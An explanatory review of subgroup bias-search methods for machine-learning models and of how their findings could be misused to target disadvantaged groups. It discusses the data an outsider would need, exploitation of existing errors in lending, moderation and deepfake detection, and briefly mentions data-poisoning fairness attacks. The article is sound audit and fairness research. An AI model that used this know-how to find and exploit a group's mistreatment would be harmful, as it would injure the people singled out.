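# How tools that detect subgroup bias could be misused against disadvantaged groups

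## What subgroup bias detection is and why it might be misused

Subgroup bias detection is the search for groups of people whom a machine-learning model treats worse than others. Banks, hospitals and government agencies use such models, trained on past cases, to decide who gets a loan, which patient a doctor sees first or which benefit claim an inspector checks. A detection tool, or "bias search", looks through many possible groups (men under 25, say, or Black women over 60) and returns the one with the worst results. This is meant to help developers address the problem by collecting better data about that group, retraining the model or withdrawing it.

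Someone with no interest in fixing the bias could also use the same result. For example, a predatory lender who learns that a bank's model wrongly rejects half the creditworthy applicants in some group could target that group, because many of its members will soon be looking for loans elsewhere. Few researchers have studied this risk directly, and most of the relevant evidence comes from related research on attacks and privacy.

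### How an accurate model can fail a group

Suppose a bank's model flags some loan applicants as likely to default, and the bank refuses everyone with a flag. Of 1,000 applicants, 900 would repay and 100 would not. The model wrongly flags 45 of the 900 and misses 15 of the 100, so it is right about 940 people, or 94%. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives (here, people who would repay) that the model wrongly flags, which is 45 out of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives (people who would default) that it misses, which is 15 out of 100, or 15%. Which rate matters more depends on the decision. A false positive here denies a loan to someone who would repay it, while a false negative in a cancer test may lead to a patient's death.

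Now suppose that the applicants belong to three races, Green, Blue and Purple, and to three age bands. Each race and each age band includes 300 of the creditworthy applicants, and the model wrongly refuses 15 in each group, so the false positive rate is 5% for every race and every age band. But only 30 creditworthy applicants are both Blue and in the youngest band, and they include all 15 Blue applicants whom the model wrongly refuses, so their false positive rate is 50%.

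The numbers are invented, but the pattern is standard. *humancompatible.detect* (Matilla, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) presents a free bias search tool with a similar toy data set, in which approvals look fair by race alone and by age alone. Given the table and the names of the two columns to check, the program returns a rule, "Race = Blue AND Age = 0-18", with a score of 0.111. This means that young Blue people's share of the refusals differs from their share of the approvals by about 11 percentage points.

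Race and age are protected attributes, meaning that law or ethics restricts unequal treatment based on them. A subgroup is any set of people defined by one or more attributes, and an intersectional subgroup is one defined by two or more protected attributes. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) use "marginal fairness" for equal treatment across single attributes and "intersectional fairness" for equal treatment across their combinations. In *Gender Shades*, a well-known 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses gender from photographs. The accuracy gaps for combinations of gender and skin tone were larger than the separate gaps for gender and for skin tone would suggest. *Gender Shades* covered only a handful of groups, but a fuller check soon involves more than a person could review.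 Matilla and colleagues note that the number of protected subgroups in US census data can reach 5,772,124,799.

### Who carries out audits

An audit is a structured test of a model's behaviour and may include a search for bias. According to *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), fairness research has mostly focused on audits by the model's developer or by a third party, either hired or independent. The paper proposes another approach, in which people report bad experiences with a system to a database and an algorithm identifies groups that report harm out of proportion to their size.

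Tool builders have been trying to make bias audits available to more people. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which describes a way to audit language models with fewer queries, is meant for civil society organisations, journalists and academics who have little money. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) applies an open-source bias search to the system that DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used to select students for checks on whether they lived where they said they did. That search also runs as a web application for people who cannot program. Wide access is good for accountability, but it also means that nobody screens the users.

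### The misuse argument, step by step

The worry can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A bias search yields a readable description of the group that a model treats worst.
2. The description is as true for a hostile reader as for a friendly one.
3. Some readers can profit from it.
4. Those readers could not have learned it as cheaply in another way.
5. So releasing the description can raise the risk to the group.

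When the data is in tables, a subgroup's description is almost certain to be readable, because designers aim for that. Němeček and colleagues restrict their search to simple combinations of attributes partly because a clear description helps a developer design a remedy for that specific group. Subgroups of photographs or text are harder to describe. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) gives the example of a practitioner who runs such a search on dash-cam photos and gets back groups of photos, which are "not immediately actionable". The tool in *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) finds clusters of similar inputs on which a model does badly, and a person then has to work out what the inputs share. d'Eon and colleagues lacked the radiology training to do this for some clusters of chest X-rays.

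A true description stays true whoever reads it, but a finding of bias can be outdated or a fluke. It describes one model at one time, and repairing the model makes it obsolete. In *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated two subgroups, only one of which really differed from the population. With 30 people in that subgroup, a common scoring method still ranked the other one higher more than 20% of the time. In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) changed only the actor's skin tone in synthetic videos. Several pairs of skin tones at first seemed to produce significantly more changes in the models' predictions, but nearly all of these results disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. A fluke misleads people who want to exploit a bias as well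 as those auditing for it, though it can still damage the reputation of the group it names.

The claim that someone could profit from misusing a bias audit needs evidence. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, suggest two motives for making a model less fair: to bias credit or loan decisions in one's own favour, and to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair. Both are plausible, but they are motives for tampering with a model, and someone who only reads an audit would need another way to gain. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, come closer to this case because they exploited bias already present in a deployed image classifier without altering it, but they used their own search rather than an audit's findings.

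Most of the argument depends on what an attacker can do with the tool or the finding that they could not do as easily without it. Running a search is easy. Matilla and colleagues' toolkit is free and designed for non-experts, and d'Eon and colleagues needed less than a minute on a single graphics processor for each search. Good data are much harder to get, because a search for the worst-treated group usually needs a large set of the model's decisions together with each person's race, sex or age, and outsiders seldom have that. Even in the Dutch case, the researchers relied on the national statistics office for figures on students' migration background, which they received only in aggregate. So a published finding probably helps an outsider without data the most and the model's owner hardly at all. It may also add little for someone who already knows the group well, such as a moneylender who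 has worked in the same neighbourhood for years.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a paper from a neighbouring field, makes this calculation openly. It measures how posts on public websites can influence the answers of AI search engines, which is useful knowledge for a manipulator. It argues for publication on the grounds that firms already sell this kind of manipulation, that manipulators can buy or observe the know-how, and that defenders need the numbers more. It still withholds the templates that would make manipulation easier. It is doubtful that the first point carries over to bias searches, because it rests on evidence of an existing market in manipulation, and no equivalent has been documented for the misuse of audit findings.

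If all four premises hold in some case, it follows only that release can raise the group's risk. Release can also lower that risk, by shaming the owner into making a repair or helping them make one, and the argument doesn't establish which effect is larger.

### What there is to misuse, and the harms that could follow

"Misuse of bias detection" can refer to misuse of the tool, the data or the finding. Anyone who has the software can run it on any model for which they have suitable data. The demographic data needed for an audit, such as records of race and disability, can harm people even if nobody searches for bias. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (2025) describes an experiment in which a classifier built from a data release was much more likely to identify people with cognitive disabilities if their own records were in the release. This put them at greater risk of discrimination, for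 instance in hiring.

A finding of subgroup bias names the group it concerns. *IndoBias* (2026), a test of language models for Indonesian stereotypes, warns that groups could suffer reputational harm if readers take a model's outputs about them out of context. The researchers therefore hid the names of government institutions and presidential candidates in their charts, but they left some results for ethnic groups under the groups' own names.

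Exploiting errors that a model already makes requires little more than the audit finding that reveals them. Enlarging those errors requires some influence over the model, usually through data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, also distinguishes attacks that exploit unequal treatment from attacks that amplify it. An attacker who wants to amplify it may not need an audit, since they can choose a victim group out of prejudice.

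Identifying members of a group is a privacy harm. Its main form is attribute inference, which means working out a person's undisclosed trait from other data or from a model's answers. Fairness work can unintentionally make this possible. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) describes an attacker who compares a biased model's predictions with those of a version corrected for bias and uses the difference to infer which subgroup a person belongs to.

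The remaining harm comes from the organisation that runs the model. It already has the tool, the data and the finding, so keeping them secret from outsiders does not stop it. It might use what it knows to treat a group worse on purpose, or to look good. *Audit Me If You Can* singles out the second, milder misuse, in which a company audits only the measures on which it does well and presents the result as reassurance.

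Members of the public recognise several of these dangers when researchers ask them. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), a study of attitudes to automated decisions, one participant discussing mortgage lending said that demographic statistics could lead to "indirect forms of discrimination" even when those statistics describe no particular applicant. Another, considering decisions about prisoners, feared that a person could penalise groups intentionally. These answers are not evidence of how often such discrimination happens.

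### What researchers have written about misuse of their own work

Researchers discuss the misuse of bias research mainly in the short statements on ethics or social impact that many machine-learning papers include. Some of these statements concern attack tools, which are designed to make a model unfair, and others concern audit tools, which are designed to find unfairness. The two kinds of statement are easy to confuse. We can learn little about audits from warnings about attack tools, because an attack does damage directly, whereas an audit harms nobody unless a hostile reader uses the result.

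Mehrabi and colleagues designed ways to poison training data so that a model disadvantages one group. Their stated aim was to make fair models more robust, but they warned that "in the wrong hands" such attack tools could let an attacker harm fairness in existing systems. Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson (2022), in *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, altered photographs so that a search engine designed to be fair gave light-skinned men an undue advantage. They call attack tools dual-use, meaning that they serve both protective and harmful ends, and they restricted access to their code. They also point out that the attack can serve as a legitimate audit of a system whose workings are secret, so the two classes overlap somewhat.

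*VISTA* (2026) presents an audit that compares image-interpreting models with their peers and looks for unusual behaviour, some of it about demographic groups. The paper's misuse warning concerns separate experiments in which a small amount of slanted training data gave a model a lasting bias. The paper lists the audit among its benefits.

Among builders of audit tools, d'Eon and colleagues were early to consider misuse. Their first concern was false security, since a search that finds nothing does not prove that a model has no systematic errors. They also acknowledged that someone could use their tool to debug a harmful system, such as surveillance technology, by finding where it fails and fixing those failures. They called this unavoidable for such a general method, but did not think it a likely use. This scenario is almost the reverse of the one in the misuse argument, because the people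 under surveillance benefit from the model's errors and are harmed when those errors are removed. The statement does not discuss readers who might identify the worst-treated group in order to hurt it.

Băltărețu and colleagues (2026) write that people can misuse bias-auditing tools, for example to rank individuals by demographics in surveillance or advertising. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, measured how far a short cue shifts a language model's choices between groups of people. In one extreme case, a single sentence about what a thoughtful assistant would do cut the rate at which a model chose one age group from 47% to 2%, and the opposite sentence raised it to 95%. They recognise that such measurements could help malicious users as well as auditors, and they report aggregate results to reduce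 the risk. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a study of conversations donated by people who reported harm from chatbots, similarly warns that people could use comparable methods to profile vulnerable users and exploit their moments of vulnerability.

The most direct warning comes from Němeček and colleagues, who build such a tool and write in an appendix that malicious users could use bias detection to target subgroups that are already disadvantaged. They mention the risk only briefly and don't show that anyone has done this or would find it worthwhile. The concern also appears to be recent. The impact statement in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025), an earlier paper with overlapping authorship, lists only benefits, although that paper's method also returns the most biased subgroup as a readable rule.

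Other specialists see no particular danger. Yang and colleagues answered "N/A" to a conference checklist question about the social impact of their subgroup search, because they considered it a general tool for exploring data, with only the general risks of such tools. Under the checklist's guidance, authors should point out harmful applications if there is a "direct path" to them, but need not do so for generic methods. Both teams may be right by that standard, because a program that takes protected attributes as input and outputs the name of the group that a working model treats worst is much closer to harming someone than a method tested on standard benchmark data with no special role for race or sex.

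## How a bias search finds the worst-treated group

Programs that find the group a model treats worst differ in how they define bad treatment and in what data they need. They also make mistakes, because many of the groups they search contain only a few people. An attacker running a bias search faces the same technical obstacles as an auditor.

### Why checking one attribute at a time fails

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example. Suppose half of a population is Black and half white, half of each race is male, and a model approves all Black men, all white women and nobody else. Each race and each sex has an approval rate of 50%, yet the model refuses every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party, and say it can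 be deliberate or accidental.

Accidental gaps seem to be common. Kearns and colleagues found similar ones when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that common techniques for making models fairer often equalise treatment across single attributes but leave substantial gaps for combinations of them. After a developer fixes a model's gaps by race and by sex, the model may therefore still treat a subgroup badly without the developer knowing.

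Checking every combination is the obvious remedy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A description can include one of three races or leave race out, and include one of four age bands or leave age out. That gives 4 × 5 = 20 descriptions, or 19 without the one that covers everybody. In the US census data that *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* uses, four attributes produce 1,229 subgroups, six produce 47,339, and fourteen produce the 5.7 billion mentioned earlier. One of the fourteen-attribute data sets, which compares Hawaii with Maine, covers only 13,837 people. Each person fits at most about 16,000 of the descriptions, so the vast majority of the 5.7 billion groups are empty.

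Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group is computationally hard in the worst case, even when the groups are simple combinations of attributes, so we should not expect any fast method to succeed on every data set. They proved this by showing that the search is equivalent to a well-known learning problem, in which a program looks for a rule that predicts a label somewhat better than chance. Ordinary learning algorithms often do well on real examples of that problem, and the same algorithms can do the search. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search groups built from 18 protected attributes in a data set on communities and crime. The hardness result therefore gives vulnerable groups little protection from a hostile searcher.

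### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

The main method in the free toolkit by Matilla and colleagues is Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, or MSD. Its input is a table with one row per person, containing their protected attributes and the decision they received. The program splits the people into those the model accepted and those it refused. For any group S, let μ(S) be the fraction of accepted people who belong to S, and ν(S) the fraction of refused people who do. The score is

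MSD(μ, ν) = sup over S of |μ(S) − ν(S)|

where "sup" means the largest value that any group reaches. The output is that value and a rule describing the group.

The table below uses invented figures that give the same score, 0.111, as the toolkit's toy example. It shows how many applicants the model approves out of 120 in each combination of race and age.

| | 0–18 | 18–30 | 30–45 | 45–60 | All ages |
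|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 45 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 120 of 480 |
| Blue | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 of 480 |
| Purple | 45 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 120 of 480 |
| All races | 90 of 360 | 90 of 360 | 90 of 360 | 90 of 360 | 360 of 1,440 |

Every race and every age band has an approval rate of 25%, but all 120 young Blue applicants were refused. They make up 0% of the 360 approvals and 11.1% of the 1,080 refusals. This difference of 11.1 percentage points is larger than for any other group, so the program returns young Blue applicants.

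It is easy to misread this score as a gap in approval rates. In the table that gap is 25 percentage points, since the model approves 0% of young Blue applicants and 25% of applicants overall. The two figures differ because MSD takes account of a group's size. Němeček and colleagues proved the exact relationship:

|μ(S) − ν(S)| = (S's share of all applicants × gap between S's approval rate and the overall rate) ÷ (overall approval rate × overall refusal rate)

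For young Blue applicants this is (1/12 × 0.25) ÷ (0.25 × 0.75), which is again 0.111. The numerator is the measure that Kearns and colleagues proposed. The denominator is the same for every group, so the same group always ranks worst on both measures, even though the values differ.

The "worst-treated" group may therefore not be the one with the worst chances. Suppose another group made up a third of all applicants and had an approval rate of 15%. It would score 0.178 and outrank a group whose applicants the model always refuses. That ranking suits an auditor who wants to reduce total unfairness, and it would also suit a predatory lender who wants many customers. It is less useful to anyone, friendly or hostile, looking for the people with the fewest alternatives.

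MSD takes an absolute value, so the highest-scoring group may be the one that the model favours most, and the user has to check. MSD also ignores whether decisions were correct, so it cannot distinguish a group that the model wrongly refuses from one whose members actually default more often. If the true outcomes are available, the user can restrict the data to people who would have repaid, and the search then finds gaps in false positive rates.

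To avoid checking billions of groups one by one, the program turns the search into a mixed-integer optimisation problem, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, those unknowns are yes-or-no choices about which attribute values the rule includes. Software for such problems can discard whole sets of rules once it has proved that none can score higher than the best rule found so far. If it finishes, the result is therefore guaranteed to be the highest-scoring group in the data. In tests on ten census data sets, it nearly always finished within the ten-minute limit.

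Němeček and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with GerryFair, a program developed from work by Kearns and colleagues. GerryFair describes a group by a weighted sum of attributes, which is harder to read than a simple rule. When the newer method searched for the same kind of group, it consistently found groups that were treated more unfairly, even when limited to five minutes. An audit with GerryFair could therefore pass a model that exceeds the permitted level of unfairness.

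### Conditional Bias Scan

MSD compares a group's share of acceptances with its share of refusals across the whole population. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, instead compare part of a protected class with similar people outside it, such as Black women with women who are not Black. Their Conditional Bias Scan needs each person's protected class, other attributes, the model's prediction and the true outcome. The user chooses the class and a definition of fairness. If the concern is false positives, the program keeps only people whose true outcome was negative and then works as follows:

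1. It estimates how likely the model would be to flag each member of the class if membership made no difference. It learns this from people outside the class, giving more weight to those whose other attributes resemble the members'.
2. It scores a candidate group by comparing the flags its members actually received with the expected number.
3. It searches for the highest-scoring group by starting from a random one and improving it one attribute at a time, and it repeats this from many starting points.
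4. It shuffles the class labels at random, repeats the whole search on the shuffled data many times, and checks whether the real group's score beats at least 95% of the best scores that shuffling produces.

The score in step 2 is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the data fit the hypothesis of bias than the hypothesis of no bias:

F(S) = max over q of Σ [Iᵢ log q − log(qÎᵢ − Îᵢ + 1)]

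The sum is over the people in S. Iᵢ is 1 if the model flagged person i and 0 otherwise, Îᵢ is the expected chance of a flag, and q is the factor by which bias multiplies the odds of a flag. Suppose the model should have flagged 20% of a group of 100 people but flagged 40%. The best-fitting q is 2.67 and the score is about 10.5. A group of ten people with the same percentages scores only about 1, because ten people provide much less evidence.

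Step 3 is fast because of how the score adds up over individuals. An attribute with four values has 15 possible combinations, but the program needs to score at most 7 of them to find the best. The search may not find the best group overall, but with many restarts it is more likely to miss by a little than by a lot. Step 4 is slow because it multiplies the running time by the number of shuffled data sets, but it corrects for the fact that a search through many groups will always find one that looks badly treated.

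Boxer and colleagues applied the scan to COMPAS, a tool that US judges commonly use when deciding whether to release someone before trial. It predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44% of Black defendants as high risk but only 19% of the others. For both sexes together, the figures were 42% and 20%. The news organisation ProPublica had already reported large racial gaps in COMPAS's errors in 2016. The scan also found that the bias was strongest against Black men, with a gap of 25 percentage points among men compared with 22 for both sexes together. That was useful to an auditor, but a hostile reader of ProPublica's article would have learned little from it.

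Which group in a dataset is treated worst depends on the definition of fairness. When Boxer and colleagues looked for people who reoffended less often than others with the same risk score, they found no significant bias against Black defendants, but they did find it against men aged 25 or over with at most five prior offences, who reoffended less often than younger men with similar scores.

A high false positive rate can also have more than one cause. In simulations, the scan for error rates flagged groups whose members had the predicted outcome more often, even when the model's probabilities for them were accurate. An auditor needs to know this because retraining the model may not close such a gap, but an attacker can exploit a group's wrongful refusals whatever their cause.

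### Searching without demographic labels

MSD and the Conditional Bias Scan both need a table of people's attributes, which photographs and free text seldom come with. The Spotlight, by d'Eon and colleagues, works without one by using the model's internal representation of its inputs. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers before making its decision. We can think of each list as a point in space, with similar inputs usually lying close together.

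The search places a soft-edged ball in this space and moves it to wherever the model does worst. The ball has a centre c and a number τ that controls its width. An input at point xᵢ gets a weight kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − c‖², 0), which is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. Each input also has a loss ℓᵢ, which measures how wrong the model is about it. The program then chooses c and τ to maximise the weighted average loss:

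Σ kᵢℓᵢ ÷ Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S

S is a minimum size, without which the ball would shrink onto the single worst error. d'Eon and colleagues settled on 2% of the data for images and 5% for other inputs, because the inputs in smaller balls had no visible theme. After finding one ball, the program reduces the losses of the inputs inside it and searches again.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to guess gender from photographs of faces. The first three searches found faces in profile, young children, and faces in shadow or partly hidden. The fourth found mostly Black faces in poor light, and the fifth found Asian faces. The search had no access to labels for race or age, but the researchers later used those labels to confirm the demographic differences. Another experiment tested a model that judges whether product reviews are positive, and the search found reviews in Spanish.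 The model had learned only from English sentences and consistently classified the Spanish ones as negative.

An organisation that never records its customers' race could use a search like this to discover that its model fails one race. So a policy of not collecting demographic data does not stop someone with access to the model from finding such a group.

### Who could get the data

The methods need quite different kinds of access:

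| Method | Decisions | True outcomes | People's attributes | Model internals | Could an outsider have this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy | Yes | Only to study errors | Yes | No | Sometimes, if records of decisions include attributes |
| Conditional Bias Scan for error rates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely, though COMPAS is an exception |
| The Spotlight | Yes, to compute losses | Yes, to compute losses | No | Yes, the final hidden layer | Yes for models anyone can download, otherwise rarely |

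Decisions are the easiest data to obtain. Some appear in public records, and if a model is open to the public, an outsider can submit their own examples and record the answers. The outsider doesn't need to know how the model works. In Kearns and colleagues' set-up, the auditor sees only protected attributes, true outcomes and decisions, and may not know which other information the model uses. Someone can therefore search a credit model's decisions for bias even if its inputs are secret.

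True outcomes can be hard to get even for the model's owner. A bank that refuses an applicant does not normally find out whether that person would have repaid the loan. To measure how often it wrongly refuses people, it would have to lend to some applicants the model flagged, or follow their borrowing elsewhere. A predatory lender trying to learn which creditworthy people a bank turns away may therefore need data that the bank itself does not have. A list of groups with low approval rates is much easier to produce, but it would mix creditworthy applicants with those who would default.

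Outsiders can run a bias search when all the data are available, as they were for COMPAS. ProPublica published the data behind its investigation, and Boxer and colleagues searched them without needing the cooperation of the tool's maker. Outsiders can sometimes get model internals too. For their experiments on product reviews and on everyday objects, d'Eon and colleagues downloaded models that other people had trained. Anyone with the same models and a set of labelled examples could repeat the search, but an outsider could not search a bank's private model this way.

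The amount of data matters as well. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* proves that with d yes-or-no attributes, and at least N people in both the accepted and the refused list, the true score exceeds the measured one by at most

4 √((2d + log(2/δ)) ÷ 2N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For 14 such attributes and 95% certainty, keeping this margin down to 0.1 takes about 26,000 accepted people and as many refused. That is a worst-case guarantee, and the experiments on census data gave good estimates with far fewer. Still, an outsider who has scraped together a few hundred cases cannot be confident of the result.

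Someone who already suspects that a model treats a particular group badly doesn't need a full search. Matilla and colleagues point out that some well-known fairness toolkits, including Fairlearn and Themis-ml, measure bias only for groups that the user names. These toolkits are enough to confirm the suspicion. Full searches are most useful to attackers who have no victim in mind and want to find out which group a model treats worst.

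### False discoveries in small groups

A search through many small groups will find some that look badly treated by chance. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 5% of creditworthy people, whoever they are. In a group of ten such people, it has about a 1.2% chance of wrongly refusing three or more. Among 1,000 separate groups of ten, we would expect it to wrongly refuse at least 30% of the people in about 12 groups, even though it treats everybody alike. A program that reports only the worst group will report one of these.

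In the extreme case, the group is defined after the fact. Kearns and colleagues observe that any imperfect model could be called unfair to a group made up of exactly the people it got wrong. Designers guard against this by allowing only groups that have a simple description and a minimum number of people. In the experiments on census data, the minimum for MSD was ten.

Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) show in *SubROC* how much difference further safeguards make. Their program searches for groups in which a model ranks people poorly, such as patients by their risk of disease. It uses a standard measure called AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A group's basic score is the AUC for the whole population minus the AUC for the group. The researchers used separate parts of each data set to train the model, search for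 groups and test whether the findings held up.

With the basic score alone, the top five groups in each of five data sets averaged only 22 to 29 people, when the minimum was 20. Only one of these 25 groups passed the significance test. The full version also raises the score for larger groups and for a balance of positive and negative cases, and it discards groups that fail the test. On four of the data sets, its top groups averaged between 311 and 6,753 people. On the fifth, which has only 690 people, none of the 41 candidate groups passed the test.

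Even with these safeguards, the search can still find small groups. When Siegl and colleagues reversed the model's predictions for a group of 54 people, the full version ranked this group first, while the basic version missed it. However, the full version also missed it when they replaced AUC with either of two other measures of ranking quality.

Combining a group's size and the severity of its treatment into one score requires choosing how much each counts. Yang and colleagues avoid this choice by letting the user set a minimum size and then searching for the most unusual group at least that large. Their method divides the population into blocks within which outcomes follow the same pattern, then joins blocks into groups. They prove that if the population does divide this way, the most unusual group consists of whole blocks plus part of at most one more. That group may therefore need a description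 such as "women under 25 or men over 60", which a program limited to a single rule cannot return. In tests on 19 data sets, the method had the best average rank across a wide range of minimum sizes. To use it on a model, an auditor would have to supply a measure of the model's errors as the outcome to study.

False discoveries are a serious obstacle for an outsider with little data, because most of what a search finds may be noise. A careful published audit makes this much less of a problem, since the auditor has already discarded the false findings.

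### Whether people can understand the results

A person has to describe each group of images, and *Where Does My Model Underperform?* tests how well people do this. The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and used two search tools, DOMINO and PLANESPOT, to find groups of images on which it often failed. For comparison, they made groups by picking the model's errors at random. Each of the three methods produced 20 groups, covering airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

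The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each looked at 12 groups without knowing where the groups came from and described the kind of image on which the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza, which gave 180 descriptions in total. The researchers then looked for further images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of that object in general. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the descriptions.

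Only 51% of the participants' descriptions were correct. The figure was 73% for DOMINO, 49% for PLANESPOT and 35% for the random errors, and only the difference between DOMINO and the random errors was statistically significant. Participants also couldn't reliably tell which of their descriptions were correct. For groups found by the two tools, descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions. The researchers suggest that the tools pick out the failures within a category, which can make the category look much worse than it is. Three people saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the tools' groups.

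The study suggests that after a search of image data, attackers and auditors alike still have much of the work to do, because they must describe the group the search found. But the study was small and concerned objects, so it does not show how well people would recognise a badly treated demographic group. It also did not test the Spotlight, although that tool too leaves the description to a person.

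### How errors affect auditors and attackers differently

A false finding has different consequences for auditors and attackers. A developer who acts on one may spend money collecting data for a group that didn't need it and make the model worse for other people. A lender who misuses the search and advertises to the wrong neighbourhood loses the cost of the advertisements. An attacker who can query the model freely can also test one guess after another and stop at the first that works, whereas an auditor must rule out every group of a reasonable size before declaring the model fair.

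A bias search that ignores groups of fewer than ten people will not expose them to a hostile reader, but it won't help them either. Němeček and colleagues accept that neglecting such groups shows that a purely technical approach to intersectional bias is inadequate.

The model's owner has one large advantage because they can use the search to repair the model. Němeček and colleagues built their search into the training process. Whenever training produces a candidate model, the search looks for a group that the candidate treats worse than a set limit allows. If it finds one, it adds a rule against that violation and training continues. On census data with up to 56 million possible groups, training never needed more than 47 rules. On new data, the unfairness slightly exceeded the limit, but it was mostly less than 1.5 times the limit and notably lower than in a model trained without the rules.

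## Exploiting the errors a model already makes

Someone who can only read an audit cannot change the model, so they have to exploit the errors it already makes. If a platform's filter misses hate speech in some language, people can abuse speakers of that language with little fear that the platform will remove the posts. If a bank wrongly refuses loans to members of a group, predatory lenders gain potential customers. If a chatbot gives a group worse information, members of that group may be easier to mislead. Researchers have measured many such disparities, but usually to show that a system is unfair, without studying whether anyone exploits them.

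### Abuse that moderation misses

Social media companies use classifiers to find hate speech, often with human moderators checking the results. A false negative leaves abuse online, while a false positive removes or hides a legitimate post. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on language and moderation, reports that the multilingual models used for this work were trained on far more English text than text in other languages and perform substantially better in English. There is little evidence of how well the models handle some kinds of speech. For example, many people mix Hindi and English in one message, but most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language text.

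*Think Outside the Data* (2025), an interview study with 22 specialists in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, gives examples of both errors. Technology companies repeatedly failed to deal with ethnic hate speech in Swahili, and they removed Tamil news articles as dangerous speech. For Arabic speakers, they left harmful content up and quietly limited the reach of posts about Palestine. Missed abuse helps someone who wants to attack a group, while wrongful removals harm the group by silencing its members.

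*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates how much moderation protects users by simulating a system in which a classifier ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and moderators review those at the top. With the best publicly available classifiers and the number of moderators reported for each language, this prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets across six languages. The study measured exposure by likes, replies and other engagement. The results varied substantially between languages, partly because the classifiers worked better in some languages than in others and partly because some languages had far more tweets to review. A bias search that examined only the classifier would miss the second cause.

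The low average also suggests that a finding of bias would not help an abuser much. If roughly three quarters of the exposure remains, most abuse reaches people even in a language that the system handles fairly well. An abuser can also post something and see whether it stays up, and people who have reported abuse in Swahili without success already know, without an audit, that the system is failing.

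### Real faces that detectors call fake

Deepfake detectors try to distinguish genuine images and videos of people from ones made or altered with AI. If a detector misses more fakes of one group, it is easier to pass off fabricated videos of that group's members as real. If it wrongly flags more genuine videos of a group, it is easier to dismiss real evidence from its members as fake. Recent studies report mainly on wrongly flagged genuine faces, so we can't use their figures to tell which groups' fakes are most likely to go undetected.

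One of the larger gaps comes from an audit of FakeFinder, an open-source tool that includes six detectors. Brennen and Ashley report in *AI Assurance* that their team labelled a set of videos by the apparent race and sex of the people in them, then tested two of the detectors. One wrongly flagged East Asian faces at 6.44 times the rate for white faces. Both detectors also had higher overall error rates for the other racial groups than for white people. The sample was small, and the team suspected that another result, for South Asian faces, reflected a shortage of examples.

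Standard detectors also have this problem. *FairReL* (2026) tested a common type of detector on six groups defined by sex and race, using the same threshold for everyone, and found the highest false positive rate among Black women. One likely cause is the training data. According to *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026), researchers noted in 2021 that the faces in these data sets were overwhelmingly white, which can lead a detector to associate demographic features with fakes.

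Developers can reduce these gaps considerably. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) presents a training method that alternates between finding the demographic divisions the detector handles worst and learning features that work across them. On a benchmark of more than a million images, the method kept the false positive rate below 2.5% and left gaps between groups several times smaller than those of the strongest competing method. Switching to such a detector would make findings about the old one obsolete.

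### False matches in face recognition

Face recognition systems are used for verification and identification. Verification, such as unlocking a phone, compares two photographs to check whether they show the same person. A false negative locks out the rightful user, while a false positive lets a stranger in. Identification compares one photograph with a database, and a false positive can put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

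The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. Its *FRTE Demographics* explains that NIST measures false matches by comparing high-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons produce a false match overall, then calculates the rate for people from five regions, five age groups and two sexes. It tests for false negatives with lower-quality photographs from airport immigration desks. False negatives depend heavily on the photograph and can arise when poor lighting leaves dark skin underexposed. False match rates vary between groups even with excellent photographs, possibly because the training data included too few people from some groups.

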